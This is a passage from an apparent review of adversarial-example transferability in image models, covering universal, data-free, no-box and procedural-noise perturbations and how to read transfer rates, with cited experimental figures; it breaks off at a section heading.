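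Waseda and colleagues built single perturbations meant to push two networks towards two different classes at once. These succeeded over 90% of the time on two of the datasets, including for pairs of networks that started from the same weights. They suggest that an altered image can contain non-robust features of several classes, and that networks weight them differently. For example, a perturbation might contain strong dog features and weaker frog features, and a network that relies more on the frog features would classify the image as a frog. On this account, the networks use overlapping patterns in the data but compute different functions.

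Waseda and colleagues repeated the test with 100 types of aircraft, so two networks would agree by chance 1% of the time. Of the targeted attacks that transferred between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, 6% to 10% caused the same mistake in both. The share was much higher for untargeted attacks. When the two networks disagreed after an untargeted attack, they often named aircraft from the same manufacturer. This suggests that similarity between classes accounts for some of the agreement under untargeted attacks, so the lower figure for targeted attacks is better evidence of shared features.

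### What raises or lowers a transfer rate

Transfer depends heavily on perturbation size. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues' perturbations of size 1.2 to 1.6 (approximately) fooled every source network but transferred at most 16% of the time, compared with 61–95% at size 23. Some attacks stop at the smallest perturbation that fools the source. Waseda and colleagues found that two such attacks hardly transferred, even to the source network from 20 epochs (passes through the training data) earlier. Those two versions must have had much in common, so a transfer rate near zero does not show that two networks have different features.

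Using several sources can also make the transfer rate misleading. In the CIFAR-10 test, Waseda and colleagues added a second source network, DenseNet-121, to the attack. The number of images that fooled both the ResNet-18 and the VGG-16 rose by just over half, from 676 to 1,058. But the transfer rate more than doubled, from 15% to 35%, because it is a share of the images that fooled the ResNet-18, and the combined attack produced only 3,012 of those. Among the transferred attacks, the share that caused the same mistake in both networks also rose, from 63% to 80%, which fits the idea that a joint attack favours patterns that several networks use.

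Counting every wrong answer as transfer can overstate it, because models also misclassify some unaltered images. One of Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifiers misclassified 21% of its unaltered training images. Four of the five attacks built on other models produced error rates of 21% to 25% on it, almost all of which is the classifier's normal error rather than transfer. The same problem may affect the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. An adversarially trained network in their tests had an error rate of about 40% under each of the three simplest attacks, although these attacks fooled other networks at very different rates. This suggests that the network gets many of the images wrong without any attack.

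A control using random noise of equal size would account for such errors and for the target's general fragility, and it can change which networks look similar. In Liu and colleagues' results, attacks built on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet on 89% of images and ResNet-101 on 87%, while noise alone fooled them on 33% and 14%. Subtracting the noise rates leaves 56 points for GoogLeNet and 73 for ResNet-101, as one would expect if the ResNets are more alike. For attacks built on any of the three ResNets, the same subtraction puts the other two ahead of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The test used only 100 images, so gaps of a few points mean little.

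The noise control doesn't affect comparisons between sources against the same target, because it subtracts the same amount from each result. It therefore doesn't change Liu and colleagues' finding that VGG-16 was about as good a source against ResNet-50 as the other two ResNets were. Gaussian noise is also a lenient control because it changes each pixel independently, whereas an attack can produce patterns that extend over many pixels. A fairer control would match the perturbation's spatial structure as well as its size.

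Preprocessing can lower the transfer rate for reasons unrelated to features. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet models, found that resizing adversarial examples significantly reduced transfer. If two networks take images of different sizes, a low rate may partly reflect the damage resizing does to the perturbation.

Transfer also depends on the source model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimates that letting the attacker use defended as well as undefended sources adds 12.6 points to the expected accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points on ImageNet. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, studied the effect of adversarially trained sources across 36 convolutional networks and transformers.

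### Transfer to newer architectures

Most recent image models are either convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image, or vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. Because the two designs process images differently, transfer between them is a harder test of the idea that networks learn the same features.

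The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers more than 100 attacks. Each attack below used a ResNet-50 as the source, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and a test set of 1,000 images. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, and ViT and Swin are transformers. The figures show the share of altered images that each target misclassified.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
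| Repeated gradient steps (I-FGSM) | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| The same with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Search for flat regions of high loss (MEF) | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Random transformations (OPS) | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

The plain attack fools the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but ViT on only 7.5%, which could be little more than ViT's ordinary error rate. A single large gradient step fools the ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images but fools ViT more often, on 11.9%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported a related pattern, that the adversarial examples hardest to resist through adversarial training tended to transfer less. This fits Demontis and colleagues' account, since repeated steps are more likely to end on a bump in the loss surface that only the source model has.

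The more successful attacks avoid such bumps. Momentum averages the gradient over earlier steps, MEF looks for perturbations that still work when the image changes slightly, and OPS applies random transformations during the search. None of them uses the target network, so the improvement comes from choosing more carefully among the source network's weaknesses.

This makes it hard to give a single transfer rate between a ResNet-50 and a ViT. The 7.5% describes a typical weakness of the ResNet-50, which the ViT mostly does not share. The 90.6% shows that the two models also have some weaknesses in common, and that someone with access only to the ResNet-50 can find them for most images. Either figure could mislead as a measure of similarity, especially since researchers develop and select attacks for high transfer. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks transferred less well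 than older ones, and blamed unfair comparisons in earlier papers.

The weaker attacks fool the convolutional targets clearly more often than the transformers, but under OPS the gap is only a few points. Part of the difference between architectures therefore depends on the attack, though without noise controls for each target it is hard to tell how much of the rest reflects fragility. The results also cover only attacks built on a ResNet-50, and transfer in the reverse direction could look quite different. For example, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that attacks transferred well from VGG-16 to Inception-v2 but not from Inception-v2 to VGG-16.

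CLIP, the best-known image-text encoder, learns to match images with their captions from a very large collection of web pages, instead of sorting photographs into a fixed list of classes as both other groups do. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reviews studies showing that CLIP encoders are vulnerable to perturbations made for individual images. According to the review, universal perturbations, each of which works on many images, transfer better across models, datasets and tasks.

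## Single perturbations that fool many images and many models

Every attack so far alters one particular image. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that fools a model on most images. This matters for shared features because an ordinary attack can fool two networks for reasons specific to the photograph. For example, if the photograph was ambiguous, both networks may already have been close to giving another label. A pattern that works on thousands of unrelated photographs cannot depend on such accidents, so if it also works on a second network, both networks must respond to something in the pattern itself.

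### One pattern for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, gave a procedure for finding such patterns. It starts with a blank perturbation v and goes through a set of training images:

1. Add v to the next image and check whether the network's label has changed.
2. If it has, leave v as it is and move on.
3. If it hasn't, find the smallest extra change that would carry the altered image across the decision boundary, and add that change to v.
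4. If v is now too large, replace it with the nearest pattern within the size limit.

The procedure repeats these passes until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the set.

The researchers computed each pattern from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, letting each pixel value change by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale, about 4% of the range. They added each pattern to 50,000 new photographs and counted how many labels changed. This fooling rate compares the network's label for each altered photograph with its label for the original, so the network's ordinary errors do not inflate it. Even a pattern computed from 500 photographs, one for every two classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photographs.

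The table gives the fooling rates, rounded to whole percentages, for six networks. Each row is the network the researchers used to build the pattern, and each column is the network they tested it on.

| Source | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | CaffeNet | VGG-F | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 78% | 74% | 57% | 64% | 54% | 58% |
| VGG-16 | 73% | 78% | 56% | 63% | 57% | 63% |
| CaffeNet | 40% | 40% | 93% | 74% | 48% | 48% |
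| VGG-F | 42% | 42% | 72% | 94% | 48% | 47% |
| GoogLeNet | 40% | 39% | 44% | 46% | 79% | 46% |
| ResNet-152 | 46% | 47% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 84% |

Transfer was highest between VGG-16 and VGG-19 and between two small early networks, VGG-F and CaffeNet. The networks in each pair have similar designs. Transfer rates for all other pairs were between 39% and 64%. The researchers called the patterns "doubly universal" because they work across both images and networks.

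The table doesn't include random noise as a control. The team tested random noise only on CaffeNet, where it changed 10% of the labels, but that noise was about half the maximum size allowed for these patterns. Liu and colleagues used noise more than twice that maximum, and it fooled three of the same networks on at most a third of images. General fragility therefore probably explains only a small part of the transfer.

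### Why one direction works on so many images

The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so its direction (the boundary's normal) shows how the boundary is oriented near that image. If these orientations were unrelated across images, no fixed pattern could do much better than random noise. A universal perturbation with a Euclidean length of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on 85% of photographs, while random noise must have a length of about 20,000 to fool it on a typical photograph.

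Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore collected the normals for many images on CaffeNet and computed their singular values, which measure how much of the collection lies along each main direction. The values fell off much faster than they do for random vectors, so most of the normals lie close to a small subspace. The team then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the 100 leading directions. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a vector drawn from the whole space.

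This explanation is incomplete. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that if the boundaries are flat and their normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace, there is a universal perturbation whose length is proportional to √m. Random noise needs a length proportional to √d, where d is the number of pixel values in the image. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, m is 999, so √m is about 32, while √d is nearly 390 for an image with about 150,000 pixel values. In deep networks, however, the normals typically span more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound too loose to explain why such small perturbations work.

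The flat account leaves out the curvature of the decision boundary. Moving an image parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, but if the boundary bends towards the image, moving far enough either way along that direction does. The researchers proved that small universal perturbations exist if the boundary bends towards most images along the same directions, and they found such shared directions in deep networks. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, adds that most of the energy (squared length) of universal perturbations lies in the subspace of these directions.

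This geometry concerns a single network. A pattern transfers to a second network if that network's boundary also bends along some of the same directions. This overlap could result from similar training data or a similar design, but we can't determine the cause from the geometry alone.

### Aiming at an early layer

A different construction ignores labels and boundaries altogether. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, picked one hidden layer and looked for the pattern that disturbs it most. A small perturbation ε changes the activations of layer i by about Jᵢ(x)ε, where the Jacobian Jᵢ(x) is a matrix that records how strongly each activation responds to each pixel value of image x. They searched for the single ε that maximises

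Σⱼ ‖Jᵢ(xⱼ)ε‖_q^q, with ‖ε‖∞ = 10,

where the sum runs over a batch of 64 images. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. The exponent q controls how far the largest changes in activation dominate the sum, and they mostly used q = 10.

The best patterns came from layers near the input. A pattern from the second pooling layer of VGG-19 changed 60% of that network's labels. The best patterns from VGG-16 and ResNet-50 changed 52% and 44% of their own networks' labels. The VGG-19 pattern did better on both networks, changing 60% of labels on VGG-16 and 47% on ResNet-50.

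The patterns look like dense webs of edges and resemble published visualisations of an edge-detecting layer in GoogLeNet. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of every architecture learn to detect low-level patterns such as edges, so edge-like noise is likely to disrupt them all. This would explain how a pattern made from one network can fool another network more effectively than that network's own pattern. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adapts the method to change only a limited set of pixels, and also reports high transfer between models.

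The result is only limited evidence that early layers share features, because the search maximises the total disturbance in a layer, not the response of any particular detector. The perturbations could transfer because early layers are all sensitive to fine, high-contrast structure, which would be possible even if their filters were quite different. A useful control would be an artificial pattern of edges, of equal size, made without using any network.

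### Patterns that people can recognise

Other universal perturbations look like objects. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared targeted universal perturbations with ordinary targeted ones. They made both by projected gradient descent under the same size limit, so the only difference was whether a perturbation had to work on one image or on many. They mainly used a ResNet-18 and a dataset that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, such as birds, dogs and trucks.

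When magnified, the ordinary perturbations looked like noise, while the universal ones contained recognisable pieces of the target class, such as bird and dog heads or the outlines of cars. To check that the network was responding to these pieces, the researchers cut 64 random patches out of a perturbation and tested each alone. The patches that most often produced the target label were the ones a person could most easily identify. This held after the researchers scaled the patches to equal strength.

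Universal perturbations also kept working, though less well, when the researchers shifted them across the image. An ordinary perturbation did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this difference follows partly from the requirement that a universal perturbation work on both an image and a shifted copy of it. If shifts largely leave the network's output unchanged, moving the image is equivalent to moving the perturbation the other way.

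Networks learn to classify photographs better from ordinary perturbations, which look like noise, than from universal ones, even though a universal perturbation can contain a visible bird's head. The team tested this by adding a perturbation towards a random class to each training image and relabelling the image with that class. A new network trained on these images can learn the classes only from the perturbations. On unperturbed photographs, it reached 74.5% accuracy after training on ordinary perturbations but only 23.2% after training on universal ones, where guessing gives 10%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 64.3% and 23.3%.

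Accuracy fell well before the perturbations became fully universal. The next table shows accuracy by the number of images the team used to optimise each perturbation.

| Images per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Recognisable shapes became obvious only when about 64 images shared a perturbation, by which point most of the label information had gone. Halving the size of ordinary perturbations left accuracy at 76.6%, so the drop to 57.1% isn't explained by two images each getting half the strength of a shared perturbation. It seems more likely that an ordinary perturbation combines many faint patterns that suit its image, and that few of these patterns remain when the same perturbation has to work on other images too.

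The universal perturbations also transferred less well than ordinary ones. Park and colleagues tested only images that had fooled the source model on a second ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. For every target class, ordinary perturbations produced the chosen label more often. This is consistent with the high rates in the six-network table, which count any change of label and include no ordinary attacks for comparison. The result suggests that networks share more of the faint patterns people cannot see than of the shapes they can. A pattern is therefore not better evidence of shared features just because it makes sense to a person.

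A universal perturbation can contain a recognisable shape, such as a bird's head, even when the network is not using a robust feature. An adversarially trained network did not respond to the standard network's universal perturbations, however much the researchers amplified them. The standard network evidently relies on a faint version of the bird's head that the other network does not use.

### Strong features or common filters

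A perturbation that works across many images and models might act like a strong feature of some class and outweigh the content of the photograph. Alternatively, it might disrupt low-level filters that all image models have, causing each network to fail in a different way.

Several studies support the first reading. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that GoogLeNet assigned most altered images to a few dominant labels, although they had not chosen a target label. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, treated a network's class scores as a vector and used correlations to separate the influence of the image from that of the perturbation. They concluded that the perturbation contains the dominant features and that the image behaves like noise in comparison. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*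 (2018) studied the directions, shared across images, in which the decision boundary is curved. According to Park and colleagues, it found class-specific patterns that people cannot interpret, and these patterns can cause misclassification but are also essential for correct classification.

Khrulkov and Oseledets provide the best evidence for the second reading, because their search used no labels and still changed around half of the networks' predictions. Their patterns also tended to leave the network uncertain. In the example they traced, the probability of VGG-19's top label fell as the pattern grew stronger, until it roughly equalled the runner-up's. A strong feature of another class should instead make the network assign that class a high probability.

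Each reading is probably right for some perturbations, depending on what the search optimizes for. Fooling rates cannot distinguish the two readings because they count any change of label. A better test is whether one fixed perturbation makes several unrelated models give the same target answer.

### One pattern for many image-text encoders

*X-Transfer Attacks* runs this test on CLIP encoders. Its untargeted version searches for one pattern that moves an image's embedding (the list of numbers an encoder outputs) away from its original value. The search optimises the pattern against a pool of encoders, concentrating at each step on the encoders that the pattern affects least, and allows each pixel value to change by up to 12/255. The researchers then tested the pattern on nine encoders outside the pool. Averaged over eight datasets, these encoders lost 48% of their accuracy when the pool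 contained one encoder, 69% when it contained 16 and 76% when it contained 64.

An existing perturbation built using three ordinary ImageNet classifiers reduced the accuracy of the same nine encoders by 51%, slightly more than the one built using a single CLIP encoder. These patterns exploit something that does not depend on whether a model learned from class labels or from captions. This fits the common-filters reading at least as well as the other reading.

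The targeted results are harder to explain by jammed filters. Here the search pulls every image towards a chosen text description. With the pool of 64, the nine unseen encoders matched the altered ImageNet photographs to that description over all 1,000 class names 57% of the time on average. The encoders must therefore associate much the same pattern with the same meaning. One such pattern, made for a description of a flying shark, led four vision-language models to mention a shark in their captions of a city skyline. Each of these models attaches a language model to an image encoder, but the four use only two encoders between them, so they are not four independent confirmations.

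The encoders can detect something different in a pattern from what a person sees. Many of the untargeted patterns resemble buildings with scraps of lettering, but one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders labelled 99% of altered CIFAR-100 images "ray" and 31% of altered scene photographs "cheese factory".

The patterns' appearance seems to come from the encoders' training data. Encoders fine-tuned on satellite imagery produced patterns that looked like satellite imagery, even when the search ran on ImageNet photographs. This suggests that the encoders exploit the same regularities in their data. Their training data also overlap considerably. Four of the nine test encoders learned from a dataset that at least one encoder in the largest pool had also used. A CLIP model had also filtered the image-text pairs in LAION-400M, one of the pool's main sources, so some encoders in the pool learned from data that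 another CLIP model had selected.

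## Perturbations made without the training data, a trained source or the same task

Two image classifiers usually have similar training images, the same task and much the same design, and any of these similarities could explain why one perturbation fools both. Several researchers have made perturbations without relying on one or more of them, mostly to show that attacks can work without them. Their experiments also show how much transfer remains as the source and target have less in common.

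### Without the training images

The usual procedure for building a universal perturbation needs hundreds or thousands of photographs. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use none. They feed the perturbation δ alone into a trained network and adjust it to produce the strongest possible activations at every convolutional layer. In symbols, they maximise

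log ∏ᵢ ‖lᵢ(δ)‖₂, with ‖δ‖∞ < 10,

where lᵢ(δ) is the list of activations at layer i and the pixel limit is on the 0–255 scale. Because the formula multiplies the layers together, a pattern that barely activates one of them scores badly. The formula contains no images and no labels. It relies on the pattern still setting off the network's filters when someone adds it to a photograph.

Two variants use some information about the data. One adds δ to random noise with the same mean and range as the training images, and the other adds it to real training images. The table shows how many labels each pattern changed on the network used to build it, across 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

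| Network | Random perturbation | No data | Noise with the data's mean and range | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 13% | 85% | 87% | 92% |
| VGG-F | 13% | 86% | 92% | 93% |
| GoogLeNet | 10% | 59% | 71% | 84% |
| VGG-16 | 9% | 45% | 63% | 78% |
| VGG-19 | 8% | 41% | 65% | 76% |
| ResNet-152 | 9% | 30% | 37% | 67% |

The disturbance grows from layer to layer. In VGG-16, the pattern made without data changed the final layer's input by about 0.87 times its original size, and the pattern made with training images changed it by about 3.2 times its original size.

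The patterns built on noise also transferred, changing an average of 45% of labels on the other five networks. The ordinary universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with the same limit and the same six networks, average 52%, so doing without photographs reduces transfer only a little. The ResNet-152 pattern worked about as well on CaffeNet (38%) as on ResNet-152 itself (37%), and the patterns from CaffeNet and VGG-F changed slightly more labels on ResNet-152 than its own pattern did. This suggests that the patterns cause a general disruption and don't exploit anything peculiar to their source.

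The ordinary procedure for making a universal perturbation depends much more on having the right images. When Mopuri and colleagues ran it on ImageNet networks with 10,000 photographs from Places-205, a dataset of scenes, the fooling rate fell from 93% to 73% on CaffeNet and from 79% to 28% on GoogLeNet. With noise instead of photographs, GoogLeNet's rate was 11%, no better than with a random perturbation. So its perturbations are fitted partly to the kind of photograph they have to work on, while the data-free pattern is fitted mainly to the network.

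"Data-free" is a slight exaggeration, since the team used 1,000 photographs from another dataset to decide when to stop the search. A larger problem is that the source network learned its filters from ImageNet, so the weights used to search for δ reflect the statistics of those images. All six networks were trained on the same data, so the source and target still have that data in common even though the attack doesn't use the images directly.

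### With a source trained on 20 images

A stricter test uses a source network that has learned very little. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) trained a new source network for each attack on only 20 photographs from two classes, including the photograph they wanted to alter. They then tested the altered photograph on eight ImageNet classifiers, each trained on 1.2 million images.

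An ordinary classifier trained on so few images mostly memorises them, so the team also used auto-encoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. Some learned to rebuild the original image, and others to restore it after a rotation. The most successful kind learned to output the same picture for every image in a class, which required it to tell the two classes apart. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight targets on the altered photographs, so lower accuracy means more transfer.

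| Source | Training images | Accuracy of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 20 | 81% |
| Auto-encoder that rebuilds the image | 20 | 58% |
| Auto-encoder that undoes a rotation | 20 | 45% |
| Auto-encoder that outputs a fixed picture per class | 20 | 34% |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 1.2 million | 36% |

The perturbations were large, up to a tenth of the pixel range, which is 1.6 times the usual limit of 16/255. But attacks on the small classifier had the same limit and were much less effective, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

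The auto-encoder that rebuilds images received no labels, yet its attacks transferred far better than the small classifier's. Li and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting and a better model of small image patches. Learning to tell images apart evidently helps too, since the auto-encoders that had to do so were better sources. But even the best kind of auto-encoder identified only 73% of new images from its two classes (guessing gives 50%), so it cannot contain anything close to the range of detectors that a 1,000-class classifier needs. Untargeted attacks can therefore transfer well between networks with very different sets of features.

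The similar success rates don't show that 20 images are as good as 1.2 million. The attacks on the auto-encoders included an extra step that strengthens the perturbation's effect on the source's middle layers, while the attack on the ResNet-50 seems to have used only gradient steps. The researchers also found that the auto-encoders' perturbations differed in kind from those built on conventional sources, so the similar rates may have different causes.

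A test on faces shows that a high limit on perturbation size can hide differences between source models. The team attacked a commercial celebrity recogniser using source models trained on ten face images each. With perturbations limited to 0.1 of the pixel range, the recogniser's accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, about the same as under attacks built on a face recognition model trained on millions of images (14%). With a limit of 0.08, its accuracy was 34% against the ten-image models and 22% against the larger-data model.

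### With an untrained source

Even an untrained network can be vulnerable. In a linear classifier with random weights w in d dimensions, the weights point in a direction unrelated to the image x, so the score w·x typically has a size of about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. A perturbation of length ε can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖, so a perturbation about 1/√d times as long as the image can usually flip the answer. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, that is about 1.8% of the image's length.

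Such an attack doesn't transfer, however, because two classifiers with random weights have almost perpendicular weight vectors in so many dimensions. High dimension alone makes both classifiers fragile, but the same perturbation fools both only if they have something in common.

BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how early in training transferability appears. He started pairs of networks from different random weights, trained them on different batches of images, and after every step compared the directions in which each was easiest to fool. In one experiment, two deep fully connected networks learned to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs. The average angle between their directions fell from nearly 90 degrees before training to below 40 degrees after one step on 128 images each, while both networks were still at 50% accuracy. BenShmuel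 found the same effect in convolutional networks and on ImageNet photographs.

He traces it to the first layer. When he trained networks for a single step on 30 images, the updates to different neurons' weights were about 73 to 76 degrees apart on average, both within a network and between two networks, compared with about 89 degrees for random vectors. In a fully connected network, each of these updates is a weighted sum of the training images. Photographs resemble one another much more than random vectors do, which probably explains the alignment. If the step is large enough, the update outweighs the random starting weights and leaves both networks sensitive to similar directions. The effect was smaller with plain gradient descent than with Adam, a common training algorithm that takes larger first steps.

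BenShmuel measured angles, not transfer rates, and ignored their sign, counting 140 degrees as 40, although at 140 degrees the attack would backfire. He compared networks at the same stage of training, so his results don't establish whether an attack built on an untrained network would fool a trained one. They do show that two networks' attack directions can align before either has learned anything useful about the classes. Gradient alignment is therefore weak evidence of shared features unless one knows how much of it was already present after the first few training steps.

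### Without any network

Khrulkov and Oseledets's edge-like patterns still need a control made without a network. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) come close to providing one in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*. They used two formulas that generate textures for films and games and involve no training. Perlin noise blends random slopes on a grid into smooth shapes, which they turned into wavy bands. Gabor noise scatters many copies of a small striped patch across the image.

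The team generated 1,000 patterns of each kind, with a limit of 16 on the 0–255 scale, and added them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Inception v3 misclassified 22% of the unaltered photographs and 27% of those with random pixel noise. The median Gabor pattern raised its error rate to 49% and the median Perlin pattern to 58%. Patterns that worked well on one network tended to work well on the others, with correlations of at least 0.80. One Perlin pattern produced these error rates:

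| Target | Unaltered photographs | With the Perlin pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | 26% | 77% |
| Inception v3 | 22% | 73% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20% | 58% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 20% | 46% |

This pattern is a favourable example, since its rate on Inception v3 equals the highest of all 1,000. But even the median pattern compares well with many attacks built on a trained source. Under the same limit in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the plain gradient attack and its momentum version fooled Inception v3 on 18% and 37% of images. The test photographs differ, so the comparison is rough. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that perturbations made without a source model or any training succeeded 98% of the time on average against ten ImageNet models.

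An untargeted transfer rate of 50% or 60% between two networks is weak evidence that both learned the same features, because perturbations generated by a formula from computer graphics can fool a network as often. Random pixel noise raised Inception v3's error rate by 5 points, while structured noise of the same maximum size typically raised it by 27 to 35 points, which confirms that pixel noise is a lenient baseline.

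The mistakes also look more like the result of disruption than of a strong feature of some other class. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label appeared on at most 10% of photographs, and errors from the Gabor patterns were spread at least as widely across labels. However, one Gabor pattern accounted for many "window screen" labels, and several networks often labelled photographs with Perlin noise "brain coral", "maze" or "shower curtain". Those labels suit the patterns, so the networks seem to share some texture detectors. The evidence for this is the labels they agree on rather than the overall error rate.

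The noise in this experiment came from formulas instead of a trained source model, but the target models were trained. Convolutional networks trained on photographs usually develop early filters that look like Gabor patches, and Co and colleagues suggest that their noise works by combining the simple features these filters detect. They attribute the transfer to the targets' shared training set, learning algorithm and convolutional layers, but do not separate the effects of the three. The researchers also used some knowledge of trained networks, since they chose these formulas because the resulting noise resembles known universal perturbations.

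Mopuri and colleagues tested a defence network whose first layers apply a fixed mathematical transform, so that only the later layers learn. This helps to separate the effect of a target's design from the effect of what it learned. Patterns made without data on a VGG-13 changed 29% of the defence network's labels and 35% of an ordinary ResNet-18's. Those made on a ResNet-18 changed 25% of the defence network's labels and 38% of a VGG-13's. Learned early filters in the target may contribute to transfer, but a good deal of transfer remains without them. Their exact contribution is unclear because the transform also damps small changes in its input, which alone would lower the rates.

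Another common explanation for adversarial examples, listed in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, is that networks rely on fine detail that people barely notice. The survey also gives the objection that networks are vulnerable to coarse patterns too. The procedural noise results support the objection and suggest that any weakness shared by all the tested networks isn't confined to one level of detail. Perlin patterns with finer bands were more effective on the standard networks, but Gabor patterns with wider stripes tended to work better on every network. Coarser patterns of both kinds did better against the adversarially trained network.

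### Different kinds of image

The source and target images can also be of different kinds. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) trains a generator, a network that produces perturbations, on one kind of image and reports that the perturbations also fool models on other kinds. The paper concludes that different datasets and models have a "common adversarial space".

Later results suggest this space is limited. *NAT* (2025), which aims its perturbations at individual neurons, compares several such generators on classifiers for bird species, aircraft models and car models. The classifiers averaged 91% accuracy on unaltered images. The 2019 method reduced this to 71%, a later one called LTP to 50%, and NAT to 41%. When the attacker could try ten of NAT's perturbations on each image, accuracy fell to 18%.

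Changing the target network made more difference than changing the subject of the images. Under LTP, the ResNet-50 classifiers kept an accuracy of 20% to 29% on all three datasets, while those based on SENet-154 and SE-ResNet-101 kept 53% to 76%. The 2019 method reduced the ResNet-50s' accuracy no more than that of the others, so the ResNet-50s were not simply fragile. The results fit the idea that LTP exploits how a network processes images in general, which depends on the network's design and on any training it had before it learned about birds or cars. If LTP mainly exploited detectors for particular objects, one would expect large differences between birds, aircraft and cars.

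### From classifiers to other tasks

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, built attacks on image classifiers and tried them on object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene, and on segmentation models, which assign a label to every pixel. A classifier's loss has no direct meaning for these tasks, so the team didn't use it. Their attack picks one hidden layer and changes the image to make that layer's activations as uniform as possible:

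minimise Std(f_k(x′)), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 16,

where f_k(x′) is the list of activations at layer k and Std is their standard deviation. They compare this to lowering the contrast of a photograph until nobody can make out the objects.

Suppose a later unit computes a weighted sum of the activations a, with weights w. A small step of size α that reduces the standard deviation changes the unit's output by −α·Cov(w, a)/Std(a). The covariance Cov(w, a) is large when high activations coincide with high weights, so a unit that responds strongly because the activations match its weights will respond less, whatever the network uses it for. This explains why the attack damages the source. For the attack to transfer, the same change to the image must also flatten the activations in a different network, and the derivation doesn't show that it will.

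In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the attack often transferred from image classifiers to models trained for other tasks. The sources were VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, and the targets were five detectors and three segmentation models. Lu and colleagues report that the detectors scored 52% lower under their attack than under the best competing attack, and the segmentation models scored 31% lower. Their attack also did more damage than the competing attacks to four of Google's commercial services, including one that reads text in images.

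Lu and colleagues' explanation is that all vision models extract similar simple features in their early layers. But when they tried different layers of VGG-16, the middle ones produced the most damaging attacks. The attack also reduced the standard deviation of the activations most in those layers, because the pixel limit restricts its effect on the first layers and activations near the output vary little to begin with. That may be why the middle layers worked best, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that networks are most alike there.

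Models for different tasks can also share training data. Most of the detectors and segmentation models used a standard classification network, such as ResNet-50 or ResNet-101, as their backbone. Developers commonly pretrain these backbones on ImageNet, the dataset used to train the source classifiers. If that happened here, the source and target models learned many of their filters from the same photographs, and their training differed mainly in its last stage.

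The procedural noise patterns are a cleaner test, because no classifier produced them. Co and colleagues added them to 1,000 photographs and ran YOLO v3, an object detector with a different design and different training images from their classifiers. They measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Random pixel noise left the score at about 0.34, while three quarters of the Perlin patterns cut the detector's normal score by half or more. With the Perlin patterns, the detector missed many more people but reported slightly fewer who weren't there. Much of the damage that classifier attacks do to detectors may therefore come from the same general sensitivity to structured noise, which would not require the two models to share object-specific features.

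## Transfer rate as a measure of how similar two networks are

A transfer rate describes a pair of networks, so one could use it to measure how similar they are. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) covers representational measures, which compare two networks' activations, and functional measures, which compare their outputs. Transfer is a functional measure that uses adversarial images instead of ordinary ones. If it is also evidence of shared internal features, it should roughly agree with the representational measures.

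### Comparing activations

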